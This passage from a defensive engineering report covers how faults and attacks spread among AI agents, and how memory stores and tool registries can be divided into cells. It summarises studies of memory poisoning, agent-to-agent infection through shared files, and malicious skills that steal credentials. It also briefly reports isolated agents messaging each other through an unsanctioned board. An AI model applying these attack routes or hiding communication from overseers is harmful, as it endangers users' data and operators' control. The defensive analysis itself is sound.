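Suppose a system has 100 cells and one of them has a contagious fault. Each cell with the fault passes it to a randomly chosen cell r times a day on average. Passing it to a cell that already has it changes nothing. If I cells have the fault, the number therefore grows by about

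r × I × (1 − I/100)

a day. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the fault runs out of new cells. After t days, the number of cells with the fault is

I(t) = 100 / (1 + 99e^(−rt))

This is called logistic growth. The table shows the results for three rates.

| Crossings per affected cell per day | After 2 days | After 4 days | After 8 days | After 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 36 | 97 |
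| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

At 0.5 crossings a day, the fault has reached about three cells after two days and 36 after eight. Halving the rate leaves about seven after eight days. In the formula, the spread depends only on the rate multiplied by the time, so finding and stopping the fault in half the time limits the damage exactly as much as halving the rate. An operator who can't reduce the exchange between cells without harming the work can try to detect faults sooner. Speed helps most in the middle of the outbreak. At 0.5 crossings a day, the fault reaches four more cells between the second day and the fourth, and another 29 between the fourth and the eighth.

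Adding cells helps much less against a contagious fault than against one that stays in one cell. If each affected cell passes the fault on at a rate of 0.5 crossings a day, the fault reaches half of 100 cells in about nine days and half of 1,000 cells in about 14. The extra 900 cells delay the fault by less than five days, whereas halving the crossing rate among the original 100 delays it by about nine.

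Detection time is counted from when the fault arrives, which may be long before the first visible harm. The false payment term could be in the memory store for three weeks before a supplier complains. At 0.5 crossings a day, nearly every cell would have it by then.

The model leaves out repairs. *AgentWorm* (2026) includes them, projecting how an attack would spread if operators clean infected agents but those agents can be infected again. The attack succeeded in 40% of attempts against the most resistant language model tested and in 84% against the most compliant. The projection assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle. If operators find and clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of all agents are infected in the long run, even with the most resistant language model.

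Cleaning half of them per cycle would still leave about 37% infected, according to the same formula. The outbreak would die out only if operators cleaned more than two-thirds per cycle. With one contact per cycle instead of five, cleaning 29% would be enough. Lower permeability therefore makes repair more feasible, though these numbers are calculated, not taken from an observed outbreak.

*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, gives a rule of thumb for the same threshold: if each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents interact with more than 1/p others. In one of its examples, the probability at the third step of a chain was about 16%, which puts the limit at about six contacts. An agent in one of the company's teams of 50 has 49 colleagues, so it could easily exceed that limit.

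An unaffected cell can help the others recover while it keeps serving its own customers. Operators can compare its tool descriptions and common records with the suspect ones, and copy clean versions back. They can also use its agents to check doubtful claims. In the logistic model, only one clean cell is left after about 18 days at 0.5 crossings a day, or after 37 days at half that rate. A clean cell can't replace another cell's private data, though, and it helps only if operators can tell that it is clean. They also need to close the route the fault took, or it may spread to the repaired cells again.

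Waiting can make the repair harder. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that dislodging an established belief from a group of agents was harder than preventing it. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it reject such claims altogether, which might help protect a cell in advance.

### Experiments on spread among agents

The spread model assumes a crossing rate, but the real rate depends on how many agents are exposed to the fault and how many of those accept it. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, separated these two factors using six copies of the model grok-4.3. They gave the agents 36 questions about fictional situations, each with two possible answers, and made one agent report a false answer to its neighbours. When the six agents formed a ring with two neighbours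 each, an average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the false answer. The average rose to 1.33 with four neighbours each, and to 1.67 when every agent was connected to all the others.

In all three networks, one-third of exposed neighbours accepted the claim, so the extra links increased the spread only by exposing more agents. For 12 of the questions, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser networks.

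The constant one-third came from the experiment's design. Each agent saw reliability scores for its own source and its neighbour's report, and two of the six agents had a source scored lower than the false report. The model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra links, but not how easily agents believe false claims in ordinary work.

Extra links matter less if agents have a fixed allowance of messages to divide among their neighbours. Niu and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of neighbours then has no effect on whether a new error starts to multiply. In their simulations of 32 agents, they counted how often an error reached at least seven. With highly susceptible agents and a fixed exposure per link, this happened in 27% of runs with 16 neighbours and 58% with 30. With a fixed allowance, it happened in 16% to 28% of runs,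 depending on the number of neighbours. A bulkhead that caps the number of messages an agent sends could therefore slow a contagious fault, even without identifying which messages are false.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a much stricter separation. Each simulated user had a personal assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants could not message each other. But the users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports, and asked their assistants to read and write them. The researchers put a hostile instruction into one file and counted how many assistants stored its goal in memory. Across 36 simulated settings with three to 12 assistants, an average of 38% of assistants stored it when running GPT-5.6 Luna, and 98% when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the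 model and the setting. On average, each assistant infected early passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others.

Private memory did not stop the attack because files still crossed between the compartments. The spread was limited more by how often assistants read infected files than by how often they then accepted the goal. An assistant that read an infected file accepted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and those assistants passed the attack to others. Operators might therefore prevent much of the spread by checking the most widely read files first. Resetting an assistant's memory is not enough, because the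 next infected file can reinfect it.

In these larger simulations, the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. The logistic model, in which growth first speeds up, may therefore exaggerate the early spread when exposure is scarce. The attack was also not easy to develop. The researchers ran 4,002 development jobs before it spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version needed access to an outside server, which strict limits on outgoing connections would block.

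Other experiments compare ways of connecting agents. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave harmful medical requests to groups of five agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model. They replaced one agent in each group with a malicious one and had another agent score the safety of the group's responses. When the five worked through a shared pool of information, the malicious agent lowered the score by 8.7% for the opening of the responses and 9.6% for the full text. In a decentralised layout, with no shared pool or leader, the drops were only 2.6% and 2.7%. Groups with a leader or several layers fell in between.

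More discussion gave the malicious agent more opportunities. In groups with a leader, the loss grew from 6.0% and 3.6% after one round to 17.2% and 18.7% after three, while decentralised groups still lost only 2% to 3%. This supports the idea that a common pool makes corrupted content more harmful. But the scores measure how safe the responses were rather than how many agents accepted a false claim, and groups of five are much smaller than a company's 1,000 agents.

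Cutting links between agents does not always make a larger group safer. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Querying language models at that scale would have been too expensive, so each agent followed probabilities extracted earlier from one of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored when they matched, and each agent remembered its last five attempts. With three of the four models, agents generally took longest to agree when each had only four neighbours. For one model and pair of words, agreement took 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. With 16 neighbours, that model's agents took at most 1.8 times as long.

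The researchers then tested how many stubborn agents, which always used the other word, it took to overturn an established choice among 10,000 agents. For most models, it took fewer in the sparse networks. With Microsoft's Phi-4, randomly placed stubborn agents had to make up about 29% of a fully connected population, but only 13% of one where each agent had four neighbours. This may be because some agents in a sparse network happen to have several stubborn neighbours, give in early and then persuade others. With Llama 3.1, it took more in the sparse population (31%) than in the fully connected one (24%).

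The stubborn agents' position mattered more than the number of links. In a network where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the median share needed was 35% if the stubborn agents had the fewest connections, 16% if the researchers placed them at random, and 3% if they had the most. In the company with 1,000 agents, a coordinating agent that everybody consults would hold one of these highly connected positions. Small cells might also be easier to capture one at a time. If the 16% held in a team of 50, eight stubborn agents would be enough, compared with 1,600 in a population of 10,000. The task was very simple, however, and a belief about a supplier may not spread the way a choice between two words does.

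A false belief could take hold quickly in a cell whose agents talk constantly. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation* found that beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, as they are in such a cell. In its experiments, the chance that an agent adopted a claim followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Agents in a cluster can hear the same claim from several colleagues, which may push them up the steep part of the curve, while a single message to another cell might have little effect.

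Researchers designed the networks in all these experiments, but operators may not know every route between their agents. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned shared board. Passaro and colleagues also describe this incident.

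## How could a shared memory store be divided?

Operators may not know every route between their agents, but they know which agents have access to a shared memory store, and they can split that store into separate databases.

### Why errors in memory last

Agents use the store to save facts (such as a supplier's payment terms), users' preferences, records of finished tasks and procedures that worked before. Many stores find entries by meaning. A program turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. When an agent starts a new task, the program converts the request the same way, finds the entries with the most similar numbers and adds them to the model's prompt. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems of this kind, which add the eight or ten closest matches.

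An error in a conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, but an error in the shared store comes back whenever a similar task does, and the agent that reads it can't see the conversation it came from. In the systems that Das and colleagues describe, memories also enter the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions and which the model gives more weight than a tool's output. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the request better.

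An entry can be right for the user who saved it and still cause errors for others. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital database whose users ask an agent to count last year's patients. One user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves this. A later user means the calendar year, but the agent applies the saved definition and answers two instead of zero. The researchers tested 34 harmless habits of this kind with GPT-4o. The habits changed other users' results in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data. The researchers chose later tasks related to the saved habits, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. In one of the two medical databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal.

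Yang and colleagues then had a model remove such personal rules before anything entered the store. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% where the store held only conversations. In one medical database, the rate fell only from 60% to 41%, because the agent also saved program code, which still contained the rules.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that models sometimes correct a false entry by themselves when it conflicts with what they learned in training. But a particular supplier's contract was probably not in the training data, so nothing the model learned there would contradict the false 90-day payment term.

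Attackers can also use this persistence. Das and colleagues tested attacks designed to make a simulated e-mail assistant send private data to the attacker. Without defences, the attacks succeeded in up to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini, even after 100 ordinary sessions in between. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content stayed in memory in 84% of runs and caused the intended harm in 50%. When asked to clean up a poisoned memory, the agents removed the malicious content without losing legitimate entries in only 56% of cases. Both studies tested single assistants, but in a store that 1,000 agents read, one malicious entry could affect all of them.

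### Four possible partition keys

According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. Sharing everything leaks private information, while separate stores prevent agents from learning from each other. A partition key lets agents share entries within a group but not across groups. The table compares four possible keys.

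| Partition key | Faults it confines | Knowledge other agents lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | False or private records about one customer | Lessons that apply to many customers, such as a new kind of fraud |
| Project | One project's habits and mistakes | Solutions that another project has already found |
| Task | Almost any error, if operators erase the store when the task ends | Everything learned in earlier tasks, including corrections |
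| Trust level of the source | Claims from e-mails, web pages and other outside content | True facts that arrive from outside, such as a supplier's new address |

The customer is the natural key when privacy matters most. Dividing the store by customer limits which data an error can affect, but not how many agents it can affect. If the company divided its store by supplier, the false payment term could harm only dealings with that supplier, but every team that buys from it would read the entry. An agent that works for several customers can also carry information between their stores in its context, so it should start a new session for each customer.

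Dividing the store by project would have prevented the mix-up over "last year" if the two users worked on different projects. It also lets agents that need each other's notes share them. Dividing it by task confines faults more tightly, but each agent then starts without notes from earlier tasks, which removes most of the benefit of having a memory.

Dividing a store by trust level separates entries by origin. Das and colleagues tested a strict version, in which the assistant saved nothing from any session in which it had read outside content. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a store searched by meaning, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 85% to 5%. The average score on ordinary tasks also fell, from 99% to 71%, and at least one type of task failed every time. A milder version would save outside content in a separate store and bar agents from making payments based on it. That should preserve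 more knowledge, but it relies on agents keeping the label that marks an entry as outside content when they summarise it.

Operators can combine keys. A company might give each project its own database and, within it, separate outside claims from facts an employee has confirmed.

### Access control is not fault isolation

Access control limits who may read or write an entry, while fault isolation limits how much a bad write or failed database can affect. Suppose the company keeps all entries in one database, labels each with its team and shows agents only their own team's entries. Even if this filter works, a malformed record that crashes the database stops all 20 teams. If the company instead runs 20 databases but doesn't check who is asking, a crash stops only one team, but any agent that knows another database's address can read it.

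If privacy is the only goal, filtering a shared store can be enough, without dividing it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemLeak, a study with invented users in which a shared store returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store stopped this, as did filtering entries by owner or checking ownership before the agent saw them.

However, a filter has to work on every path to the data. The database company Neo4j warns in its documentation, *Cross-agent memory sharing*, that storing a user's identifier with an entry does not automatically restrict every search. It advises developers to rely on the boundary between workspaces or databases, and to check permissions before each call.

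Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, built one of the more detailed systems for access control. It has a private tier for each user and a shared tier. Every entry carries a permanent record of when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which data sources they used. An agent may read an entry only if two conditions hold:

- The user it is serving may use all the agents that contributed to the entry.
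- The agent itself may use all the data sources behind the entry.

If a manager withdraws an agent's access to the sales database, the agent also loses every entry that drew on that database.

The researchers, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, had five simulated users put questions about news articles to six specialised agents. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory cut calls to the underlying databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy was similar, so the main drawback of separate memories in this test was repeated work. Rezazadeh and colleagues caution that simulated users may not reflect real companies, and that the language models in the system may occasionally break its rules.

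Access control doesn't check whether an entry is true. If the purchasing agent is allowed to write payment terms, the system delivers its false 90-day record to every agent allowed to read it. Access control also conflicts with other aims. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories with 2,218 hidden checks and found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting permissions and forgetting what users had asked to delete.

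### MemClaw: a commercial service tested by its makers

Margalit and colleagues studied these problems on a running service. They distinguish four ways in which a memory shared by a fleet of agents can fail:

- **Unauthorised leakage:** an agent retrieves an entry that it has no right to see.
- **Stale propagation:** one agent updates a customer's address, but another continues to use the old one.
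- **Contradiction persistence:** two incompatible entries both remain in use.
- **Provenance collapse:** an agent retrieves a fact but can't find out who wrote it, when, or from what source.

MemClaw, a shared memory service, labels each entry with its tenant, its fleet, the agent that wrote it and the agents that may see it. Its test program, ArgusFleet, sends requests to the live service and compares the answers with what the rules allow.

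For the leakage test, the researchers created four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. The rules forbade 164 of these 192 searches, but 72 of the forbidden ones (44%) returned the secret. Only 20 of the forbidden searches came from agents in the same fleet as the secret's owner, so at least 52 leaks crossed from one fleet to another. Four of the 28 permitted searches failed to return the secret.

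An agent can also fetch an entry directly if it knows the entry's identifier. MemClaw assigns trust levels, and agents at level 1 may not read other fleets' entries. However, one level-1 agent was able to fetch another fleet's entry. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct fetches checked only the agent's tenant. The researchers reported the gap, and it was fixed the next day. In a retest that covered direct fetches but not searches, level-1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to fetch other fleets' entries.

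The propagation test gave a more favourable result. One agent saved 40 facts for its fleet. Three other agents in the fleet found them in 117 of 120 attempts, and two agents outside it found none in 80 attempts. This is only weak evidence that the fleets are separate, because it is hard to reconcile with the first test, where searches across fleets did produce leaks. In another test, which used eight facts, the median time before another agent in the fleet could find a new entry was 0.83 seconds, so a false entry could reach a whole fleet before anybody had a chance to check it.

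ArgusFleet also saved 50 chains of four entries, with each entry linked to the one before, and traced all 50 back to their first entry with the correct writers. The test program supplied the links, so this shows that MemClaw preserves them but not that agents would record them.

In the contradiction test, two safeguards conflicted. ArgusFleet wrote pairs of incompatible facts in 200 runs. In the 90 runs where both entries got into the store, MemClaw always marked the older one as outdated. But a duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries before the service could compare them. Some of the invented sentences were too alike, but real contradictions are often alike too. "Invoices are due after 30 days" can differ from a false version by a single number, so such a filter might reject the correction. And if the true entry came first, a rule that favours the newer entry would replace it with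 the false one.

Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their own service, and they published their test program so that others can repeat the work. They reported unflattering results, which makes the study more credible, but they tested only one service and did not compare it with others. The study provides a good deal of evidence about access control but little about fault isolation. They used a single tenant, so they did not test the separation between tenants. They also did not test what happens when a database fails or a record crashes it.

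### Twenty memory cells

The company with 1,000 agents could use both. In one hypothetical design, each of its 20 teams has a memory cell with its own database and search software for its 50 agents. An agent's credentials work only in its own cell, so it can't write to another team's. If one database fails, only that team's 50 agents lose their notes.

Each cell also holds a read-only copy of a common layer of facts that several teams need, such as contract terms. If the system that updates this layer fails, agents can still read their cells' copies. The layer excludes procedures because *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks through conversations, memories and reusable skills, and found agents most vulnerable to attacks through skills.

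An entry moves from a cell to the common layer in four steps:

1. An agent nominates the entry and names the document behind it.
2. The entry waits for 14 days, and only its own cell can read it during that time.
3. A separate checking program compares the entry with a document that has authority over the fact. For payment terms, this is the signed contract and not an e-mail.
4. The operators add the entry to one cell's copy of the common layer, then to five, then to all 20.

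*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on records from one running system, treats this kind of promotion as a separate problem from deciding who may read what. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) provides a precedent for a read-only layer. It describes workspaces that colleagues can load, query and extend with their own data without changing the original. The complete design is still a proposal, and some parts have more evidence than others.

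| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| A separate database for each team | Established for cloud services; MemLeak tested split memories for privacy, with invented users |
| Credentials limited to one cell | Margalit and colleagues tested similar limits between fleets and found gaps, one of which they retested after a fix |
| Read-only common layer | Described for shared workspaces; a proposal for memory cells |
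| A record of each entry's source | Tested in MemClaw, with links that the test program supplied |
| Delay and source check before promotion | Proposal |
| Release to a few cells first | Established for software; a proposal for memory entries |

The whole design would be hard to test at present. *AIM* (2026), another proposal for shared memory, notes that no existing benchmark measures whether a memory stays correct while several agents update it at once.

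### One false entry

Suppose the purchasing agent that misread the supplier's e-mail saves the false 90-day term in its team's cell. If the cell is as fast as MemClaw, the other 49 agents on the team can find the entry about a second later. In an undivided store, all 1,000 agents could find it. The next day, a second purchasing agent uses the entry to write a payment schedule and saves that too.

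On the third day, an agent nominates the payment term for the common layer because other teams pay the same supplier. This starts the 14-day waiting period, which ends too early to help if the supplier takes three weeks to complain. The source check still catches the error, because the program opens the contract and finds a term of 30 days. It rejects the entry and alerts the purchasing team, which corrects the record and follows the links to the schedule that depended on it.

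Five percent of the company's agents have been able to read the entry for a little over two weeks. Its effects may have spread further, because the design divides only the memory store. If the purchasing team e-mailed its schedule to the finance team, the error left the cell without the entry being promoted. If the entry had been true, the other teams would have waited just as long to learn it.

The check would have failed if the program had used the e-mail as its source and misread it in the same way. It would also have failed if the e-mail had been false and the program had lacked a contract to compare it with.

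### How promotion can reach every cell

A false entry that passes the check reaches all 20 cells, so promotion is a possible common cause of failure. Some invented numbers show how often this might happen. Suppose each cell saves 200 entries a day and 1% are false. The company then gets 40 false entries a day. If agents nominate 2% of all entries, true or false, the candidates include 0.8 false ones a day. If half of these come to light during the delay and the check catches 90% of the rest, the number that gets through is

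0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 a day,

or about 15 a year.

In an undivided store, 1,000 agents could read each of the 40 false entries added per day, for a total of 40,000 exposures. In the divided store, only 50 agents can read each local entry, so the total falls to 40 × 50 = 2,000. Promotion exposes the other 950 agents to an average of 0.04 false entries a day, which adds 0.04 × 950 = 38 exposures. The cells remove about 95% of the exposure, but the 15 false entries promoted each year can mislead every team at once, and agents may trust them more because they have passed a check.

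The result depends heavily on how independent the check is. If the checking program uses the same language model as the agents, it may repeat their mistakes. If it caught only half of the false entries instead of 90%, 0.2 a day would get through, or 73 a year. A different model, a simple program that compares numbers, or a human reviewer would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the agents.

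A longer delay helps only with errors that come to light on their own, and an entry that nobody uses during the delay is not really tested. If half of the remaining errors come to light every 14 days, extending the delay from 14 to 28 days reduces the share that gets through from half to a quarter, but every true fact also arrives two weeks later.

The company might also require two cells to report the same fact before promoting it to the common layer. This works only if the cells learned it from separate sources. Two teams may have read the same misleading e-mail, or one may have received the other's schedule. Once a false entry is in the common layer, agents in all 20 cells may write notes based on it, and these would look like 20 confirmations. The check should therefore count original documents instead of entries.

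Such notes also make a false entry hard to withdraw. If agents in each cell write three notes based on it, deleting the entry from the common layer leaves 60 notes in 20 databases. Operators can find them only if the agents recorded where each note came from. The same applies to personal data. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) points out that users of a shared memory need a way to inspect and delete what agents have learned from them, and in a divided store a deletion has to reach every copy.

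The promotion program could also have a bug that promotes thousands of unchecked entries or empties the common layer, much as Cloudflare's clean-up program withdrew address ranges that customers were still using. Releasing changes to one cell first would reveal a record that crashes the database, but probably not a false payment term that looks plausible. The operators could also limit how many entries the program can add or remove in a day, and let each cell keep its previous copy of the common layer.

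Urgent corrections can't wait 14 days, so the company needs a faster route for them. But a bug or an attacker could reach every cell within minutes through that route. The operators could reduce this risk by using the fast route only to withdraw entries, up to the daily cap, and sending replacements through the normal check. At worst, agents would then temporarily lack some true facts and have to look them up in the original documents.

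## How could tools and registries be divided?

A faulty tool can do harm at the first call, because agents use tools to pay invoices, send e-mails and change files, whereas a false record in the memory store does no harm until an agent acts on it. Suppose all 1,000 agents at the example company use the same payment tool. How far a fault in that tool spreads depends on where the fault enters.

### From registry entry to result

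Many tools reach agents through an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol. The path from publication to use has six steps:

1. The publisher lists the tool in a registry, with a description, a version number and the place to find the software. A wrong entry reaches everyone who looks up the tool afterwards, which can mean thousands of companies if the registry is public.
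2. The company downloads the software and runs it, or connects to a copy on the provider's machines. A faulty download reaches only the agents whose copy the company has updated. A faulty change to a remote tool can reach every connected agent at once, including other companies' agents.
3. The agent's software fetches a list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's prompt. As *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* points out, the model often reads these before it calls anything, and they can influence which tool it picks. A description that exaggerates what one tool can do may draw work away from a better one.
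4. The tool uses a credential, such as a key or a token, to get into the bank account. If all 1,000 agents rely on one credential, a thief who steals it can do whatever any of them could, and cancelling it stops them all.
5. The agent calls the tool through software that connects many agents to many tools. A status report from an AI company, Anthropic's *Elevated errors using Claude.ai connectors, API server tools, and API MCP Connectors* (2025), records a fault that hit several kinds of tool connection together and took more than two hours to resolve.
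6. The result goes into the model's prompt, and the agent may copy it into the memory store. A tool that serves several tenants can also return one tenant's data to another.

Tools that look unrelated may depend on the same supplier. The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 also disrupted the MCP server of Asana, a maker of project management software, because the server kept data in a Cloudflare storage service. Asana (2025) reported errors for about 100 users over three hours.

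### Asana: one server for many customers

Asana had a more serious problem earlier that year with its MCP server, released on 1 May 2025, which let customers' AI programs work with their projects and tasks. On 4 June Asana found a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another. The security company UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which ruled out a hack, and adds that nothing indicated other users had viewed the data. The data at risk included comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

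The bug had apparently been there since the release, so the exposure lasted about 34 days. Asana took the server offline, notified customers on 16 June and restored the service the next day. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

Only customers who had opted in to the MCP server were at risk. A separate instance for each customer, with access only to that customer's data, would probably have prevented the exposure if the server itself mixed up the customers, but not if the mix-up occurred in a database behind the server. The public notices don't describe the bug in enough detail to tell which happened.

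Asana has since replaced the server. Asana explains in its developer guide that tokens for the new server don't work with its ordinary programming interface, so "the blast radius is contained" if somebody steals one. The tokens expire after an hour, and a developer can restrict an app to chosen workspaces. But each authorisation covers every tool on the server, including tools that Asana adds later. If Asana added a tool that deletes projects, any connected agent could use it immediately if its user had permission to delete projects.

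### Smithery: one credential for 3,000 servers

Smithery is a registry that also hosts MCP servers for their publishers. On 10 June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found a weakness in how Smithery prepared new servers for hosting. It exposed a credential for an account with 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. Anyone with this credential could run commands on those servers and collect the keys that customers' programs sent to them. GitGuardian told Smithery on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness.

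Smithery's hosted servers were separate applications, so a crash in one would not necessarily have affected the others. But the control plane's credential worked on all of them. Smithery needed the credential only to store software, yet anyone holding it could also control running servers. A narrower credential would have limited the damage, although access to the stored software might have been dangerous too.

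Smithery could also have divided the servers among 20 accounts, each with its own credential. One leaked credential would then have exposed about 160 servers. Each account would also have needed its own machine for preparing new servers, because a single machine holding all 20 credentials could have leaked them together.

GitGuardian also found that most MCP servers use long-lived keys to reach other services. A stolen key works until somebody notices and cancels it, whereas an Asana access token expires within an hour.

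### ClawHub: malicious skills in a public registry

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A skill is a package of instructions, often with program code, that teaches an agent a task. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classified 341 of them, or 12%, as malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. Many looked like useful tools but tried to steal passwords and other private data. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%.

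Other counts differ. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts and reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. Koi sells protection against such software, but it published the names of the 341 skills, so others could check them. All these figures count malicious skills, not the agents that installed them, so they don't measure blast radius.

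Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing separated a skill from the agent's own authority. Once installed, a malicious skill could therefore act through any account the agent was logged in to. If each skill had run with its own limited credentials, a fake weather tool could not have read the user's e-mail.

A company that made its agents wait 14 days before installing any new skill, and checked for warnings in the meantime, would probably also have avoided most of the 341. Secure Blink dates the first wave of uploads to 27–29 January and the end of Koi's audit to 2 February.

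### A separate tool for each team

The example company could run 20 instances of its payment tool, one for each team, and give each instance a credential that can spend only that team's budget. If an agent's request crashed one instance, 50 agents rather than 1,000 would be unable to pay invoices. Someone who stole one credential could spend only one team's budget.

The current version of MCP makes extra instances easier to run. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 release, explains that servers no longer need to keep a session for each connected program, so any instance can answer any request without shared session storage. This removes one piece of shared state, but it also makes it easier to put all instances in one large pool, where an agent that retries a poison pill could crash them one after another. To limit the crashes to one team, the company has to give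 each team's instances their own network address.

A tool that must keep data between calls can now return a handle, such as the number of a draft payment, which the agent includes in its next call. If all teams share one instance of the tool, it must check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller's team. Margalit and colleagues found that such a check was missing in MemClaw, where an agent could fetch another fleet's entry by its identifier. If each team has its own instance, a wrong handle can at worst open another of that team's drafts.

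Cached copies need similar care. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now mark the tool lists and documents they return as "public" or "private", and only public ones may be stored in a cache shared by several users. If a server wrongly marked a customer's contract as public, a shared cache could give it to another user.

The new version also forbids programs from using a credential from one login service with another. But 20 teams could still use the same credential for the same bank, so the company has to separate the teams' credentials itself. It could even give every agent its own credential, but if a provider then reset all connections, as Asana did, staff would have to restore 1,000 instead of 20. OpenAI also asked a small fraction of users to reconnect by hand after a fault in its system for connecting outside apps.

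Limits on each team's calls can keep one team from overloading a shared tool. Suppose the bank accepts 100 payment requests a second from the company, and one team's agents get stuck in a loop and use the whole allowance. A gateway in front of the tool could cap each team at 20 requests a second. It would then take five runaway teams to use up the allowance, while a busy team could still send four times its equal share. MCP requests now carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the message, so a gateway can count calls to each tool without reading the message. The gateway should also keep a separate pool of connections for each tool, for the same reason that the invoicing service needed one for its credit checks.

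All 20 instances still run the same code. Many MCP tools also use the same few software libraries, which developers download nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement. A defect in one of these libraries could affect tools from many publishers.

### Mirrors and pinned versions

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official MCP registry as a store of information about tools, whose software is hosted elsewhere. Marketplaces and companies copy its entries into their own registries, and agents' software is meant to use those copies instead of the official registry. The launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), already anticipated private sub-registries for companies with strict security requirements.

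A local copy protects the company against faults in the official registry, which is still in preview and might delete its data. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* also warns that the registry has no uptime guarantee. If it failed, agents could still find tools in the copy, but the company would receive no new entries.

A mirror that copies everything offers no protection against harmful tools. The guide suggests fetching new entries about once an hour, so a malicious tool could reach the mirror within an hour of its publication. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry verify that a publisher controls the account or domain in the tool's name, but leave security scans to others. Their moderation policy covers only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a working tool with a confusing description could stay in the registry.

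The company needs a sub-registry that contains only tools it has approved. If its teams use 60 tools, staff review 60 instead of thousands. The sub-registry should also pin each tool to an exact version, so that agents don't automatically receive the newest one. The Model Context Protocol's versioning rules support this, because each published version needs a unique number and the publisher can't change its description later.

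A version number doesn't prove that the software is unchanged. For stronger protection, the company can use a hash of the software, which changes if anybody alters the file. The Model Context Protocol guide to package types allows publishers to identify some packages by hash and requires a hash for one format. But the registry doesn't check that hash against the file, so the company should check it before approving a tool.

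Pinning works less well for remote tools, because the provider can change the software without changing its address. A gateway could compare the provider's current tool descriptions with the ones the company approved, and block calls if they differ. It would not detect a change in the tool's behavior if the description stayed the same.

All 1,000 agents still share the sub-registry, and even separate registries may be linked through their logins. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP tools, describes in *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* a flaw in the official registry's software that could let a rogue registry reuse a publisher's proof of identity to publish in another registry. Version 1.7.6 fixed the flaw.

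### Releasing an update one group at a time

In the earlier example of a bad deployment, an update describes the payment tool's amounts in euros instead of cents. An agent that needs to pay a supplier €500 enters 500, and the supplier receives €5. An accountant notices the error after six hours.

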